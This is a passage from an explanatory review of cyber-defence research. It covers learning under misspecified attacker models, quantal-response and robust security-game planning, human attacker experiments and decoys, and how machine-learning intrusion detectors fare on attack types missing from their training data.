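In COL, the defender therefore computes π by simulating the attacker's planning, which requires the attacker's payoffs and fallback rule, and a range of planning horizons.

If play settles down, it reaches a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, which the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. Each player does the best they can given the model they believe, and no other model in their set would fit the resulting data better, with fit measured by relative entropy as in the previous section. Unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the players' expectations about each other can be wrong.

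Even the best of a defender's attacker models can be so inaccurate that correct updating leads the defender to conclude there is no intruder. Suppose an intruder triggers alerts in 10% of periods, and the defender considers three explanations: no intrusion (alerts in 5% of periods), a quiet intruder (20%) and a noisy intruder (50%). If 100 periods bring ten alerts, the evidence strongly favours the quiet intruder over the noisy one, but it favours no intrusion over the quiet intruder by about 5 to 1. After 500 periods at the same rate, that ratio grows to about 3,000 to 1.

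### What the proofs guarantee

Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender's probabilities eventually concentrate on the models that fit best, as long as the true model stops changing. They don't show how long this takes and leave that question to future work.

They prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, the result is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove that it does settle down. In their example, with one server and two extreme candidate models of the sensor, such an equilibrium may not exist or may not be unique.

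Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, show how settling down can fail. They study a learner who, as in COL, draws a model at random from the current probabilities and acts as if it were true. With two wrong models that recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

- One model fits better whichever action the learner takes, and the learner ends up believing it.
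- Each model's recommended action produces data that support that model. The learner then locks on to one of them, possibly the worse one, and chance decides which.
- Each model's recommended action produces data that count against it. The learner switches back and forth forever.

Dai and colleagues give the example of a firm with two wrong theories of demand, which either settles on one price or keeps changing it even though demand never changes. A security team with two wrong theories about where intruders hide could likewise settle on one way of monitoring or keep switching. Endless switching is consistent with the theorem about best fits because the two models fit the accumulated data equally well in the long run. Dai and colleagues analyse a simpler problem than the intrusion game, so their result shows that COL's way of learning can cycle, but not that it does so in practice.

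The guarantee about costs is weaker than it first appears. According to the defender's chosen model, rollout never does worse than the fallback rule, but that says nothing about the true cost if the model is wrong. A second result assumes that the model predicts the game correctly for the whole look-ahead of ℓ periods. It then limits how far the defender's cost can be from the best possible:

gap with rollout ≤ (2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ)) × gap with the fallback rule

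Here γ is the weight of next period's costs relative to this period's. Most of the experiments use γ = 0.99 and look one period ahead, so the formula allows a gap larger than the fallback rule's by a factor of 198. The factor drops below 1 only when the look-ahead reaches 528 periods, and computing time grows exponentially with the look-ahead. Rollout usually does far better than this bound, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

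### The tests on 64 virtual servers

Hammar and colleagues built a virtual copy of a company network with 64 servers, including its switches, gateways and decoys, and ran ten types of attack on it. They measured the alerts about 100,000 times to estimate z. Most of the learning experiments then used a simulation with ten servers.

When the defender had to decide whether the attacker planned one or two periods ahead, the defender's probabilities settled on the right answer after five periods. Telling apart two possible numbers of legitimate users took 18 periods, and the probabilities never settled when the number of users changed in every period. The defender's costs rose with the size of the error in the assumed model.

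The comparison with Snort, the signature-based system from the first section, ran on the virtual network itself. In each period the defender saw no alert, a medium-priority alert or a high-priority alert, and could block the address it came from. Halfway through the test, after 50 periods, the alert patterns changed:

| Alert | Clients, before | Attacker, before | Clients, after | Attacker, after |
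|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium-priority alert was three times as likely to come from the attacker as from a client, and afterwards the ratio was reversed. A fixed rule that blocks medium-priority alerts is therefore sensible in the first half and harmful in the second.

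Snort ran with two fixed settings, one blocking high-priority alerts and the other medium-priority ones. The medium-priority setting blocked more attacker traffic than the high-priority setting, but also more client traffic. COL blocked about as much attacker traffic as the medium-priority setting and about as little client traffic as the high-priority one.

This was an easy test of learning about an attacker. The simulated attacker attacked in every period regardless of the defence, and the defender's set contained exactly two models, each of which was true at some point. The test shows that COL can detect a change when the new model is already in its set. In one case the true model was missing from the set, but the missing value was the probability that an attack succeeds. None of the tests had a defender who misjudged what the attacker wanted, which was the mistake with NotPetya.

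The table compares convergence times with those of other methods, including two kinds of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Time to converge |
|---|---|
| COL, 2 guesses about the attacker's planning, 1 model of the game | 6.7 minutes |
| COL, 8 guesses, 1 model | 137 minutes |
| COL, 1 guess, 192 models | 30 minutes |
| COL, 4 guesses, 192 models | 195 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) against a fixed attacker | 9.2 minutes |
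| Reinforcement learning (NFSP) against a learning attacker | about 919 minutes |
| Fictitious play | about 4,800 minutes |
| Alternating best responses | did not converge |

COL was much faster than the other methods that face a changing opponent, but its smallest version took about as long as reinforcement learning against a fixed attacker. Hammar and colleagues say that a direct comparison isn't feasible because the methods compute different kinds of solution and rest on different assumptions about what the players know. Uncertainty about the attacker also slowed COL down. Going from two to eight guesses about the attacker's planning made it 20 times slower, whereas handling 192 models of the game took fairly little time.

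### How accurate does the evidence model have to be?

*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026), a simulation study, suggests that a rough model of the evidence can be good enough if the defender stays uncertain. It simulates a chemical plant in which a group of sensor readings suddenly stops changing. Either a network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen, and the two faults look identical. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes, and replacing the module takes about an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant may drift into an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and correctly identifies the fault 97% of the time.

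The study trains decision rules on simulated incidents, trying every available action and recording its cost. If it records the costs with the true cause known, investigating is the best choice in only about 1% of decisions, because there is nothing left to find out. If it instead simulates both causes and weights the costs by how likely the defender believes each cause to be, investigating is best in 15.5% of the ambiguous decisions in a realistic mix of incidents. In a harder set, it is best in 33% of the ambiguous decisions where the plant has no backup channel for the readings.

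On the harder set, the rule trained on belief-weighted costs lost 11% less, relative to the best available action, than the rule trained on costs with the cause known. In the realistic mix, the difference was too small to be reliable.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani then put errors into the beliefs behind the training data. Halving or doubling the weight of the evidence did no measurable harm overall, even when the starting odds were also wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Treating the likelier cause as certain did cause harm. On the harder set, the rule trained with the cause known was already losing 2.2 cost points per decision, and this error added another 0.59. A second scoring method gave a similar figure, but with too much uncertainty to rule out chance.

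The example with five silent periods suggests why moderate errors matter so little. If the defender has assumed the right intruder, the correct belief is 0.45%. Halving the weight of the evidence gives 2.2%, and doubling it gives 0.02%. All three are far below the one-third at which the defender would act, so the decision is the same. Certainty is different because it leaves the defender no reason to investigate.

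The result doesn't cover an intruder who lies idle. Silence is then not evidence, so its correct weight is zero, and any weight the defender gives it is wrong by more than a factor of two. The incidents in the study are faults, such as broken links, which don't react to the people looking for them. Mohammadi Ruzbahani expects the tolerance for errors to carry over to attacks only where the defender roughly knows how the evidence arises, and points out that an attacker can forge or suppress that evidence.

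## How can a defender hedge against attackers who do not choose as the model predicts?

A defender can assume that the attacker makes mistakes, limit the damage from an unexpected choice, or prepare for several kinds of attacker at once. In practice, this mostly means defending more heavily than would be necessary against a perfectly rational attacker. The extra protection is often worthwhile because a Stackelberg plan tends to leave the attacker almost indifferent between two choices and relies on the attacker making the one that is better for the defender.

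### How people behave when they play the attacker

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021) ran an online game in which participants play employees who steal data from their company. Two security analysts each watch one of six computers at a time. Every computer shows a reward, a penalty and the probability that an analyst is watching it. The participant picks a computer and may then see a warning that an analyst is watching it. They can then attack, or withdraw and earn nothing.

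Some of the warnings are bluffs. A monitored computer always produces a warning, and an unmonitored one produces a warning with probability:

P(false warning) = (m × penalty) / ((1 − m) × reward)

One of the computers had a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a monitoring probability m of 36%, so it gave a false warning 56% of the time when it was not monitored. Half of all its warnings were therefore false, and attacking after a warning earned 0 on average, the same as withdrawing. The theory assumes that an attacker who faces this tie withdraws.

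| Warnings | Participants | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some false | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Some false, and participants know how many | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |
| None | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |

The warnings deterred some attacks, but people still attacked more than 70% of the time after a warning, whereas the theory predicts they never would.

The prediction could fail this badly without any participant making a mistake that lowered their average winnings. With the computer in the example, a participant who obeys every warning attacks in 28% of turns and wins 5 each time, for an average of 1.4 per turn. A participant who ignores the warnings wins 5 in 64% of turns and loses 5 in the other 36%, which also averages 1.4.

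A follow-up experiment provides better evidence of mistakes. Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, gave 99 participants only true warnings for the first ten turns. After that, the program went back to true warnings whenever it calculated that restoring trust was worth the extra attacks. Attacking after a true warning always loses points, and in the example a participant who ignores true warnings earns 1.4 per turn instead of 3.2. Yet about 44% of participants attacked at least 95% of the time, and the program gave them almost nothing but true warnings. In a survey afterwards, about 23% of this group reported ignoring the warnings. The scheme worked as intended on the other participants, but overall the defender did only marginally better than with the original bluffs.

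Cranford and colleagues attribute the behaviour to memory. People judge an attack by how similar attacks turned out before, so one successful attack after a warning makes them less likely to believe the next warning. In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney and colleagues (2019) improved the defender's results by basing the warnings on a model fitted to how people had responded.

### Planning for an attacker who makes mistakes

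Quantal response treats departures from best response as random errors, with costly errors less common than cheap ones. The probability that the attacker chooses option j is:

P(j) = exp(λ·U_j) / Σ exp(λ·U_k)

U_j is the attacker's average payoff from option j, and the sum runs over all the options. The number λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a best response.

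In the earlier monitoring game, the attacker gains 2 from an undetected attack and loses 8 from a detected one. Monitoring catches 80% of attacks. The defender loses 1 for each period of monitoring and 25 for each missed attack. If the defender monitors a share m of the time, an attack earns the attacker 2 − 8m on average.

Under the Stackelberg plan, the defender monitors slightly more than 25% of the time, so that attacking is barely unprofitable, and expects to lose 0.25 per period. But a quantal attacker hardly responds to such a small difference in payoff and attacks in about half of all periods, so the defender loses about 10.25 per period. This is true for any λ if the margin above 25% is small enough.

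A defender who plans for an attacker with λ = 1 monitors 81% of the time and loses 0.91. For λ = 5, the best rate is about 41% and the loss is 0.44. Overestimating the attacker's rationality causes the larger loss. A defender who plans for λ = 5 loses about 4.1 if λ is really 1, while one who plans for λ = 1 loses 0.81 if λ is really 5.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) estimates λ from an online game modelled on Los Angeles International Airport, in which three guards protect eight gates. The participant sees how often the guards cover each gate and chooses one to attack, for a payoff between −10 and 10. The estimated λ was 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. At these values, if one gate is worth a point less than another on average, the workers choose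 it 46% as often as the better gate and the unit members 40% as often.

The experts were therefore only slightly closer to best response. In all 22 sets of payoffs, a defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse against the experts than one based on a model of human choice, and 19 of the differences were statistically significant.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes tests that are more realistic than choosing a gate on a screen. Security professionals play attackers on a simulated company network, and the exercises contain triggers for particular biases, such as loss aversion and reluctance to abandon an approach after investing effort in it.

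Quantal response also poorly described how people play the airport game. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared its predictions with participants' choices for 100 sets of payoffs, and a statistical test rejected the predictions in 83 of them. When they fitted λ separately to 15 sets, the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a defender can't safely reuse a value from one situation in another.

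Nguyen and colleagues improved the fit by changing what the attacker tries to maximise. They kept the formula but replaced the average payoff with a simple score:

score = −9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

Coverage is the share of the time that a guard protects the gate, and the penalty is a negative number. This score adds up the numbers on the screen, whereas an attacker who calculates averages would multiply each payoff by its probability. Raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points cuts the odds that an attacker chooses it by about 63%. The new rule fitted 51 of the 100 sets, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

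A fitted rule like this needs data on past attacks, and the attacker may tamper with them. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) studies an attacker who behaves misleadingly while the defender is learning.

### Limiting the damage from an unexpected choice

A defender can also limit the harm from an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. COBRA, an early method, prepares for the choice that would harm the defender most among those that give the attacker a payoff within a fixed distance ε of the best available. It offers no protection against a choice just outside that distance.

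Pita and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a sliding limit in a method called MATCH. For every choice the attacker might make instead of the best response, the defence must satisfy:

defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's loss from not choosing the best response

If a choice barely lowers the attacker's payoff, it can barely lower the defender's, while a serious blunder may do the defender more damage. The defender sets this limit by choosing β. With a very large β, the limit hardly matters and the result is the Stackelberg plan, while β = 0 gives the minimax defence.

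In the monitoring game, an attacker who attacks when holding off would be better gives up 8m − 2, and the attack costs the defender 25 − 20m. With β = 10, the condition is:

25 − 20m ≤ 10 × (8m − 2)

The smallest m that satisfies it is 45%. With β = 1 it is about 96%. (β = 1 is strict here because the defender has more at stake than the attacker. In the airport game, where both sides' payoffs lie between −10 and 10, it is a moderate setting.)

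A defender using minimax planning prepares for the attacker's most harmful choice, whether or not that choice makes sense for the attacker. In a zero-sum game, this plan caps the defender's expected loss.

A related method minimises the largest possible *regret*, which is how much more the defender loses than with the best defence against the same attacker. Suppose the attacker may attack at any fixed frequency. If no attack comes, a defender who always monitors has a regret of 1, the full expense of monitoring. Monitoring 95% of the time limits the regret to 0.95 at any attack frequency.

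The table gives the defender's expected loss per period in the monitoring game.

| Plan | Monitoring rate | Loss if the attacker best-responds | Loss if the attacker is noisy (λ = 1) | Loss if the attacker always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | just over 25% | 0.25 | 10.25 | 20.25 |
| MATCH, β = 10 | 45% | 0.45 | 3.14 | 16.45 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 81% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 9.61 |
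| Minimax regret | 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 6.95 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 6.68 |
| Minimax | 100% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 6.00 |

Against a perfectly rational attacker, even the most cautious plan increases the defender's loss by only 0.75 over the Stackelberg plan, because monitoring adds little to that loss. In the airport game, by contrast, the defender has only three guards, so protecting one gate more heavily exposes another.

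MATCH protects against unexpected choices but not against wrong payoffs, because the limit depends on how much payoff the attacker loses with each choice. With β = 100, the defender in the monitoring game monitors 27% of the time. If an undetected attack is worth 4 to the attacker instead of the assumed 2, even a perfectly rational attacker attacks in every period.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in 104 versions of the airport game, in which 363 people played 8,823 games. With β = 1 throughout, MATCH was significantly better for the defender in 44 versions and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the rest. When they refitted λ in 15 of the versions where MATCH had done better, MATCH was still better in 8 and worse in none. MATCH was also far quicker to compute.

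A year later, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the result by using their fitted score:

| Attackers | Fitted score significantly better | No clear difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, weights from the 8-gate game | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

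The fitted score's advantage shrank when the people or the game differed from those in the data, and recovered after refitting. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same score and tuned β, the fitted plan led by only 5 versions to 3. These experiments suggest modelling the attacker when there are relevant data and using a limit like MATCH when there aren't, as will often be the case for a defender against network intruders.

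### Preparing for several kinds of attacker

A Bayesian Stackelberg plan deals with uncertainty about what the attacker wants. If attacker type i has probability p_i, the defender chooses the defence that minimises:

expected loss = Σ p_i × (loss when type i best-responds)

The earlier calculation for the monitoring game was a plan of this kind. It showed that the defender should monitor 41.7% of the time instead of 25% if there is more than a 0.8% chance that an undetected attack is worth 4 to the attacker. But the plan still assumes that every attacker type best-responds, so the problem with ties remains. If the defender monitors just over 41.7% of the time, an attacker with a gain of 4 is almost indifferent between attacking and not attacking. An attacker whose choices are noisy would then attack about half the time, and the defender would lose about 8.75 per period.

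These plans can also be hard to compute. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) proves that finding the Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard in a class of games that includes security games with attacker types. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium instead and performs well in experiments.

A Nash equilibrium is the natural solution if the attacker chooses without seeing the defence, and a Stackelberg equilibrium if the attacker sees it first. *Security Games With Unknown Adversarial Strategies* (Garnaev, Baykal-Gursoy and Poor, 2016) considers a defender who doesn't know which situation applies.

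In the monitoring game, the defender should use the Stackelberg plan whether or not the attacker can see the defence. It does as well as the Nash plan against an attacker who can't, and it also deters a rational attacker who can.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves a similar result for a large class of games about guarding targets. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The patrol system at Los Angeles airport satisfies this condition. Li and colleagues point out, however, that the two solutions generally differ when there are several attacker types. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's goals may therefore also have to consider whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy.

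Real attackers may see only part of the defence. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes a 2009 experiment by Pita and colleagues in which human attackers had limited observations of the guards. The most successful defence accounted for *anchoring*, a bias in how people estimate the probabilities of the defender's actions.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, use attacker types to design the detector itself. They extend the classification game of Dritsoula and colleagues, whose method works for only one kind of strategic attacker. Suppose that an event v, such as a login or a payment, gains an attacker of type i an amount u_i(v) if undetected and costs that attacker l_i(v) if detected. If the detector flags v with probability π, the attacker earns on average:

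(1 − π)·u_i(v) − π·l_i(v)

The defender decides how much each type may earn at most, an allowance G_i. To enforce every allowance, the detector has to flag v with at least this probability:

π(v) = the largest value, over all types, of (u_i(v) − G_i) / (u_i(v) + l_i(v))

If the result is negative, the detector never flags v. Flagging more often than necessary would only add false alarms. The defender therefore chooses only one number per attacker type, even if there are billions of possible events. Higher allowances mean more damage from attacks but fewer false alarms.

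Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 European card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. A thief gains the amount of the payment if undetected and nothing otherwise, so the detector flags a payment of A euros with probability 1 − G/A if A is larger than the allowance G. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction of the payment's amount. When that fraction is 0.6%, the detector flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which implies an allowance of about €70. At 7.4%, the detector flags the same payment only about 10% of the time, which implies an allowance of about €630.

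The defender can find good allowances from labelled examples without knowing how common each attacker type is or what normal activity looks like, but still needs the full list of types and what each event is worth to each type. The card example has only one type, so it illustrates the detection rule but doesn't test the hedge.

### Decoys and the cost of a tie

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of quantal planning in computer security. The defender places a decoy on one machine in a network, chosen at random with probabilities that the attacker knows. The attacker then attacks one machine without knowing where the decoy is. The defender gains if the attacker hits the decoy and loses otherwise. The test uses two networks, with 8 and 16 machines that have real vulnerabilities. Each network is played with payoffs from version 2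 and from version 3 of CVSS, a standard system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities, which makes four games.

For each of four games, Rahman and colleagues computed a Stackelberg plan and six quantal plans, one for each assumed λ of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50. They then simulated attackers whose true λ was one of these values. In every game, the quantal plan beat the Stackelberg plan for all 36 combinations of assumed and true λ.

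With the version 3 scores, the gains on the 16-machine network were small. The defender lost about 77 points per attack under either plan, and the quantal plans reduced the loss by 0.03 to 0.49 points, or 0.19 on average.

Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal plans to win by spreading decoys over more machines. But the two kinds of plan turned out to use the same five machines with nearly the same probabilities. The difference comes from a tie. Under the Stackelberg plan, the attacker is indifferent between three servers with the Log4Shell flaw and two gateways with the Ripple20 flaws. The defender loses 76.92 if the attacker chooses a server and about 78.2 if the attacker chooses a gateway. The Stackelberg calculation assumes that the attacker chooses a server, whereas a quantal attacker chooses each of the five equally often. The average loss is then:

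(3 × 76.92 + 2 × 78.2) / 5 ≈ 77.43

This agrees with the simulations, in which the Stackelberg plan lost between 77.41 and 77.45.

The tie can increase the defender's loss much more with the older version 2 scores. In that 16-machine game, the Stackelberg plan leaves nine machines tied, and the defender's loss ranges from 63.1 to 91.7 depending on which one the attacker chooses. The calculated loss is 63.1, but the simulated loss was about 80. The quantal plan for λ = 2 lost 65.5 against the attacker it was designed for, more than 14 points less than the Stackelberg plan.

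The usual justification for the Stackelberg assumption is that the defender can shift the probabilities slightly to make the preferred target strictly better for the attacker. A slight shift isn't enough against a quantal attacker. At λ = 2, the preferred target has to be worth 2.3 points more than another target for the attacker to choose it 100 times as often, and a change that large may leave the defender worse off elsewhere.

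The 144 wins aren't independent evidence, because they come from four games built from the same eight vulnerabilities. Each game has a single Stackelberg plan, which fails for the same reason every time.

In a second test, Rahman and colleagues checked whether the quantal plan still works if the attacker doesn't follow the quantal formula. They ran the plan for λ = 2 against 18 attackers on the 16-machine network with version 3 scores. It beat the Stackelberg plan against 12 of them, including attackers with a different pattern of random errors and attackers who settle for any target that is nearly the best. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who picks whichever of the nearly tied targets hurts the defender most. Two results were effectively draws.

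The quantal plan lost 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four attackers, about as much as it gained against typical noisy ones. One of the four best-responds to decoys placed uniformly at random. The other three best-respond to the actual plan most or half of the time and otherwise choose at random. Rahman and colleagues describe these four as nearly flawless best responders, which hardly fits an attacker who chooses at random half the time. The scores suggest instead that these attackers happened to break the tie the way the Stackelberg plan assumes. A defender who can't predict how the attacker will break ties risks losing 0.24 points with the quantal plan but could gain up to 1.08.

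The paper's abstract reports much larger gains, of 46% to 175%. These come from a third test, with 25 different payoff settings, and are defined as the improvement in the defender's average score relative to the Stackelberg plan's. By that definition, the published scores for the standard settings give an improvement of only 0.25% (0.19 points on 77.44), and even the game with the older scores gives only about 18%. Yet the 25 settings include the standard ones, and the smallest gain reported for any of them is 46%. Rahman and colleagues rescale the payoffs for each setting, which may explain part of the gap, but the percentages don't fit the stated definition. The gains in points are more reliable, and Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest.

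They suggest a default λ of 5 and cite human studies that found values between 0.5 and 2. But λ multiplies the payoffs, so a value can't be carried directly between games with different payoff scales. In the airport game payoffs run from −10 to 10, while in the decoy game an attack that avoids the decoy can be worth about 100 to the attacker. The λ of 0.77 for online workers would correspond to roughly 0.1 in the decoy game, below the lowest value in the 144 comparisons. One of the two draws in the second test was against the least rational of the quantal attackers, so the advantage may be small against people who err as often as those in the laboratory.

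A defender who doesn't want to pick a value of λ can plan for the average over all six values or for the worst of them. On the 16-machine network with version 3 scores, both approaches gave an average loss of 77.22, compared with 77.25 for the plan with λ = 2 and 77.44 for the Stackelberg plan.

Rahman and colleagues report the defender's score but not how often the attacker hits the decoy. For the Stackelberg plan with version 3 scores, the rate can be calculated from their other figures. The decoy is always on one of the five tied machines and a quantal attacker chooses each of them 20% of the time, so one attack in five hits it. They give no hit rate for the quantal plans, so a better score could mean that the defender catches more attackers or that the attackers who escape do less damage.

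## How well do learning-based detectors find attacks they were not trained on?

Learning-based detectors have caught anywhere from almost none to almost all of the attacks they were not trained on, and a detector's score on familiar attacks poorly predicts its score on new ones. In one careful test from November 2026, four classifiers caught at least 99.9% of familiar attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but only 23% to 76% on average when a whole kind of attack was missing from their training data. Two standard anomaly detectors did worse. Newer designs that model each server or service separately have scored far higher.

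### The training set as a model of the attacker

A classifier learns from labelled events, so its training set replaces the attack model used in a likelihood-ratio detector, and nobody has to specify what the attacker will do. But the attacks in the training set determine which traces the classifier learns to recognise, and types of attack with few examples have little influence on what it learns. The classifier works well if future attackers behave roughly like the ones in the data.

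Its overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks it meets:

overall detection rate = Σ (share of attacks of each kind) × (detection rate for that kind)

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attacks of the kinds in its training data and 30% of a new kind. If 5% of attacks are new, it catches:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 95.6%

If 60% are new, it catches:

0.40 × 99% + 0.60 × 30% = 57.6%

The classifier and its false-alarm rate are the same in both cases. Only the attackers have changed, and the defender may not notice because missed attacks raise no alarms.

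A strategic attacker can choose the share of each kind of attack, which an ordinary test set fixes in advance. If the new kind is as profitable as the old ones and no harder to carry out, an attacker who knows the detection rates will use only the new kind, and the overall detection rate will fall to the 30% for that kind.

Anomaly detectors can be trained without specifying a mix of attacks, but they rely on attacks looking unusual and on the training data containing few or none of them.

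### A warning from 2010

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) is the best-known statement of the problem. Researchers had published many learning-based detectors, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks where machine learning had succeeded, and much harder. Learning algorithms are good at recognising activity that resembles their training examples, but defenders wanted them to find activity unlike any of those examples. The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that the training data cover everything that matters.

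They also noted that errors have serious consequences, that normal traffic varies enormously, and that an operator can't tell what an event means from an alarm that only flags it as unusual. They advised researchers to narrow a detector's scope, to prefer classification to outlier detection, and to find out what a detector can and can't catch, and why.

Since then, classifiers have reached scores close to 100% on the standard benchmarks, and researchers have corrected some of those benchmarks and begun using large pretrained models alongside the older methods. More studies also test detectors on attacks, networks or years that the training data don't cover.

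### Leaving out one kind of attack

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four classifiers on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a benchmark recorded over five days on a test network. Each record is a *flow*, which summarises one connection by its packet counts, sizes and timing. Two of the classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The other two, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer, are neural networks. Zaro trained each classifier on harmless traffic and five of the six attack families, set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and tested it on the sixth family.

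The table gives the average detection rates over five runs with different random samples. The last two columns are for anomaly detectors, which were trained only on harmless traffic.

| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
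| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

All four classifiers caught every DDoS attack without being trained on any, probably because these floods of traffic resemble the DoS attacks that were in the training data. But when the training data included DDoS and left out DoS, the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS flows.

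Chance also mattered a great deal. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. Only the random sample and the random starting point of the training differed between runs, so a defender who trained a detector once could not know which result to expect. (The botnet and web rows are the least reliable, with 221 and 32 test flows per run.)

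The averages weight every attack family equally. Weighting every flow equally instead raises XGBoost's average from 40% to 70%, because the easily detected DoS and DDoS attacks produce most of the flows. Both averages follow the formula for the overall detection rate, with different shares for the families.

Zaro also tried classifiers that name the kind of attack and raise an alarm when they aren't confident that a flow is harmless. This increased XGBoost's average to 52.7% but lowered random forest's to 67.0%. On a second benchmark, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the ordinary classifiers did better, with averages of 83.3% for random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN.

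Many studies report only the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which hides this kind of failure. The AUC is the probability that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless event. XGBoost's AUC for unseen port scans was 0.949, although it caught only 10% of them. If every scan scored higher than 94.9% of harmless flows and lower than the rest, the AUC would also be 0.949, but a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch none of them.

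Leaving an attack family out of training is not quite a test of *zero-day* attacks, which exploit vulnerabilities the defenders don't yet know about. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reviews incidents from 20 years and finds that they exploited undisclosed vulnerabilities but involved no new kinds of behaviour. A classifier might therefore catch an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw and then scans the network in a familiar way. It might still miss the break-in itself if the flow record looks like that of any other connection.

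### Detectors that learn only normal traffic

The two anomaly detectors in Zaro's test failed even though their AUCs averaged 0.88 and 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of harmless flows to be detected, which is hard because harmless traffic includes many rare and strange flows. The anomaly detector in the earlier Gaussian example had a similar problem.

Both detectors used a single model for all harmless traffic. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a detector that learns what is normal for each server. Its test went through CIC-IDS2017 day by day, starting with a Monday that contains no attacks, and measured performance on attacks from the whole week. The results are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with *precision*, the share of alarms that are real:

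F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The detector had an F1 score of 97.6% after training on Monday's traffic alone. Two detectors trained on labelled attacks scored 78.6% and 63.3% after Tuesday, and caught up only once they had examples from the full week. The test favours a detector that models normal traffic, because harmless activity probably changes less from day to day on a test network than in a real company.

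In *IDSMorph*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an anomaly detector for a month in a research organisation. They first trained it on a day of recordings from an internet backbone to summarise traffic. Once installed, the detector groups similar accesses to each service, treats the largest group as normal and keeps updating that baseline without labels. Red-team operators, who play the attackers in security exercises, chose their own methods and timing.

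The detector caught all the attacks, with an F1 score of 99.99%. The month's traffic contained 2.27 billion records, fewer than about 11,000 of them malicious, so a score that high implies only a few false alarms. Collins's rule of one false alarm per eight-hour shift would have allowed about 90 for the month.

This result is unusually good, and there are reasons to expect weaker performance elsewhere. The operators attacked test systems in a controlled part of the network, which may have made their traffic easier to distinguish. The labels cover only the operators' attacks, so the remaining traffic was not necessarily all harmless. Performance also depends on how similar two flows must be to count as the same service. In a separate test, raising this threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 reduced the F1 score from 99.9% to 96.0%, and lowering it to 0.8 reduced the score to 91.0%. A defender with no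 labelled attacks would find it hard to choose the best threshold.

Fu and colleagues also assume that most behaviour in the detector's reference groups is harmless. The detector can't classify traffic to a service until it has processed enough traffic to that service, and they acknowledge that sustained contamination of the traffic it learns from remains a problem.

### Moving to another network

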